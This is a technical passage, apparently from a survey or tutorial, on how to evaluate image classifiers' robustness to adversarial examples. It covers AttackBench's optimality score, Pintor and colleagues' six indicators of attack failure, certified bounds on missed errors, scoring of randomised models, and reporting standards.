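Another option is to give every attack the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* stops each one after 2,000 passes through the network, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps, and keeps the best adversarial example found by then. It plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and compares the area under this curve, $A$, with the area $A^*$ for all the tested attacks combined:

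$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

Here ρ is accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks fool the model on every image. Suppose ρ is 90% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, so their product is 0.09. If the areas are 0.045 for one attack and 0.040 for the combination, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.040) = 0.045/0.050, or 90%.

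An attack may score low because of how it used its compute budget. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. The main difference was that the second used five random starts instead of one. The benchmark searches for the smallest successful change by running the attack at one perturbation limit after another, and the extra starts used up the 2,000 allowed passes before the search reached the smaller limits. Restarts can therefore lower an attack's score when passes are limited, even if they would help without a limit.

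The score also measures distance from the best known attacks, which may all miss the same errors. 2,000 passes are not always enough. The ensembles that Scionis and colleagues tested came closer to the worst case with 12,000 queries than with 4,000.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use the same benchmark to argue that uneven budgets and faulty code can make a robustness certification worthless. They urge evaluators to check an attack's code before relying on it, since the same attack can perform very differently in different libraries.

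Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with five random starts on a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues and measured 69.4% accuracy. Croce and Hein, who invented Auto-PGD, had measured 61.7% with a single run of 100 steps on a network with the same name and clean accuracy. Five runs should lower accuracy at least as much as one, so something was probably wrong with Doldo and colleagues' set-up. That casts doubt on the conclusion that fixed-step PGD is often the stronger attack.

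### Six signs of a failed attack

Besides an attack's final success rate, an evaluator can look at what happened during the run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic checks for this.

| Sign of failure | Check | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass |
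| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among random points very close to the image | Average many gradients |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the model at some step but returned a later point that doesn't | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss improved by 1% or more of its total change during the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole system |
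| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | Change the loss |

Only the fourth check concerns the length of the attack. Suppose the best loss rises from 0.2 to 1.0 over a run and is 0.98 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps contributed 0.02 of the 0.8 increase, or 2.5%, so the attack stopped too soon.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to the ensemble that Pang and colleagues had tested with a ten-step attack. The fourth check flagged every image, and increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. The flag was correct but uninformative, because the check looks for progress in the last ten steps, and any progress in a ten-step attack falls within them.

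The other checks catch failures that look like convergence. Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network to output probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which makes the gradient vanish. The network kept 95% accuracy under the original attack, and the loss curve was flat because the attack never moved from its starting point. The first and last checks detected the problem, but the fourth did not. After Pintor and colleagues fixed the gradient, accuracy fell to 1%.

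On a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defense, their improved attack lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two of the checks still flagged some images. They concluded that a longer attack might lower accuracy further. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of another network with this defense to 0.16%, which supports that conclusion.

The checks can also raise doubts that are hard to interpret. The last one flagged between two and ten of the ten images tested on each of six published defenses, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. An attack that gets stuck when there is no limit on the perturbation has a flaw. But the flaw may affect the search only far from the original image, so the attack didn't necessarily miss errors within the budget. Passing all six checks doesn't prove robustness either, as they point out, just as passing a set of software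 tests doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

### How many errors attacks still miss

A certificate puts an upper limit on how many vulnerable images an attack may have missed. The MNIST network that AutoAttack reduced to 93.96% accuracy classifies 98.38% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy under attack is proven to be at least 93.32%. Between 442 and 506 of the 10,000 test images are therefore vulnerable. The table shows how many of them each attack found, based on accuracy figures from Croce and Hein.

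| Attack | Images broken | Share of vulnerable images found |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, targeted | 154 | 30–35% |
| Test by the network's designers | 200 | 40–45% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 306 | 60–69% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 350 | 69–79% |
| Square Attack | 441 | 87–99.8% |
| All four in AutoAttack | 442 | 87–100% |

The 64 images that AutoAttack may have missed are few out of 10,000, but they could be as much as 13% of the vulnerable ones. The gradient-based attacks missed many more. Without a certificate, a designer who used only those attacks could not have told this from their accuracy figures, which were all between 94.9% and 96.8%.

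For very small networks, an exact solver can find the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine networks per dataset, each with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They compared the true distances with the smallest distances found by seven simpler methods, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and random noise.

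With settings chosen for thoroughness, the pool of attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. The extra computation helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The choice of attacks mattered more than the number, and leaving out random noise and the one-step fast gradient sign method made almost no difference.

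A small error in distance can still affect robust accuracy. Suppose the true distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the attacks overestimate each by 4%. At a budget of 0.1, they miss every image whose true distance is between 0.096 and 0.1. These images make up about 2% of the total, so measured accuracy is about two percentage points too high.

These results probably show attacks at their best. Marro and Lombardi left out the cases the solver couldn't finish (12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and attacks may do worse on those. The networks were also tiny, and none used a defense that masks gradients. WRN-28-10 has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest of them, so nobody can check whether the error is as small there.

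### Repeated tries on randomised models

With restarts, an image usually counts as broken if any try succeeds. This rule is correct for a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, but not for one that makes random choices. In the first case, a single wrong answer proves that an adversarial example exists.

Suppose such a model labels an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time. It has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 tries, and is almost certain to make one in 1,000. An evaluator who applies the usual rule to 1,000 tries would therefore report an accuracy near zero on unaltered images. The same thing happens within one long run of PGD if the attack checks the label at every step and stops at the first error.

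To avoid this, the evaluator can separate the search from the scoring. The attack chooses one altered image, using averages over the model's random choices. The evaluator then runs the model on that image many times with fresh random choices and records how often the model is wrong. If the error rate is 30%, compared with 1% for the original image, the attack had a real effect.

Croce and Hein follow much of this procedure. They average 20 gradients at each step and report mean accuracy over five runs of the model. For each image, they use the attack that did best on average over the five runs. But choosing among attacks can bring back some of the bias if the same five runs are used both to choose the attack and to score it. Suppose three attacks each leave the model right 90% of the time on some image. The one that does best over five runs will appear, on average, to leave it right only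 79% of the time, just by chance. Scoring the chosen attack on new runs removes this bias, which matters only for images on which the model's answer varies.

The threat model should also state how many tries the attacker gets. If an altered image causes an error 30% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds 97% of the time. Evaluators should also report the chance of an error in ten tries with the unaltered image, which is about 10% in this example.

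A designer can make the answer steadier by taking a vote. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) add random noise inside the network, draw 100 answers and return the most common one. This adds only about 2% to the computation because only the last layers run 100 times. If single answers are right 99% of the time, the vote is practically never wrong, and the usual rule for restarts is safe again. But for images near the boundary, where single answers might be right only 60% of the time, a vote between two labels still fails or ties about 3% of the time, so repeated tries remain misleading.

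Addepalli and colleagues' network can also reject an image when the vote is close, which complicates the score. They report a robust accuracy of 56.2% on CIFAR-10, but this leaves out the 23% of images that the network rejected under at least one attack and never accepted with a wrong label. They also report that the network accepted and correctly classified 43.2% of all test images under every attack. A reader comparing this defense with one that never rejects images needs to know which figure covers the whole test set.

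When an attack on a randomised model fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random choices constant and trying again. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls.

### What a paper should report

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to list every attack they used and its settings, especially the number of steps. They prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of near-identical ones. They also ask designers to release their code and trained weights, so that anyone who doubts the stopping point can run the attack for longer.

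A reader who wants to judge the budget also needs to see how accuracy changed as the attack grew. For an imaginary CIFAR-10 network of type WRN-28-10, tested on 1,000 images, the report could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| PGD from one start: 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps | 54.0%, 53.8%, 53.8% |
| PGD with 100 steps: 10, 100 and 1,000 starts | 53.1%, 52.6%, 52.1% |
| Surviving images on which PGD repeated a point | 94%, after a median of 40 steps |
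| All attacks combined, including AutoAttack | 51.7% |
| Passes per surviving image | 109,000 forward, 104,000 backward |

From the first row alone, the attack would seem to have finished. The second row shows that it hadn't, because each tenfold increase in starts still broke five more images. The third explains why extra steps were useless, and the last lets a reader compare the budget with that of another paper. At the speed assumed earlier, the whole test would take about 12 GPU hours. With 1,000 images, the final figure has a sampling margin of about three points either way, so the designers couldn't use it to claim a one-point lead over a defense that someone else had tested on different images.
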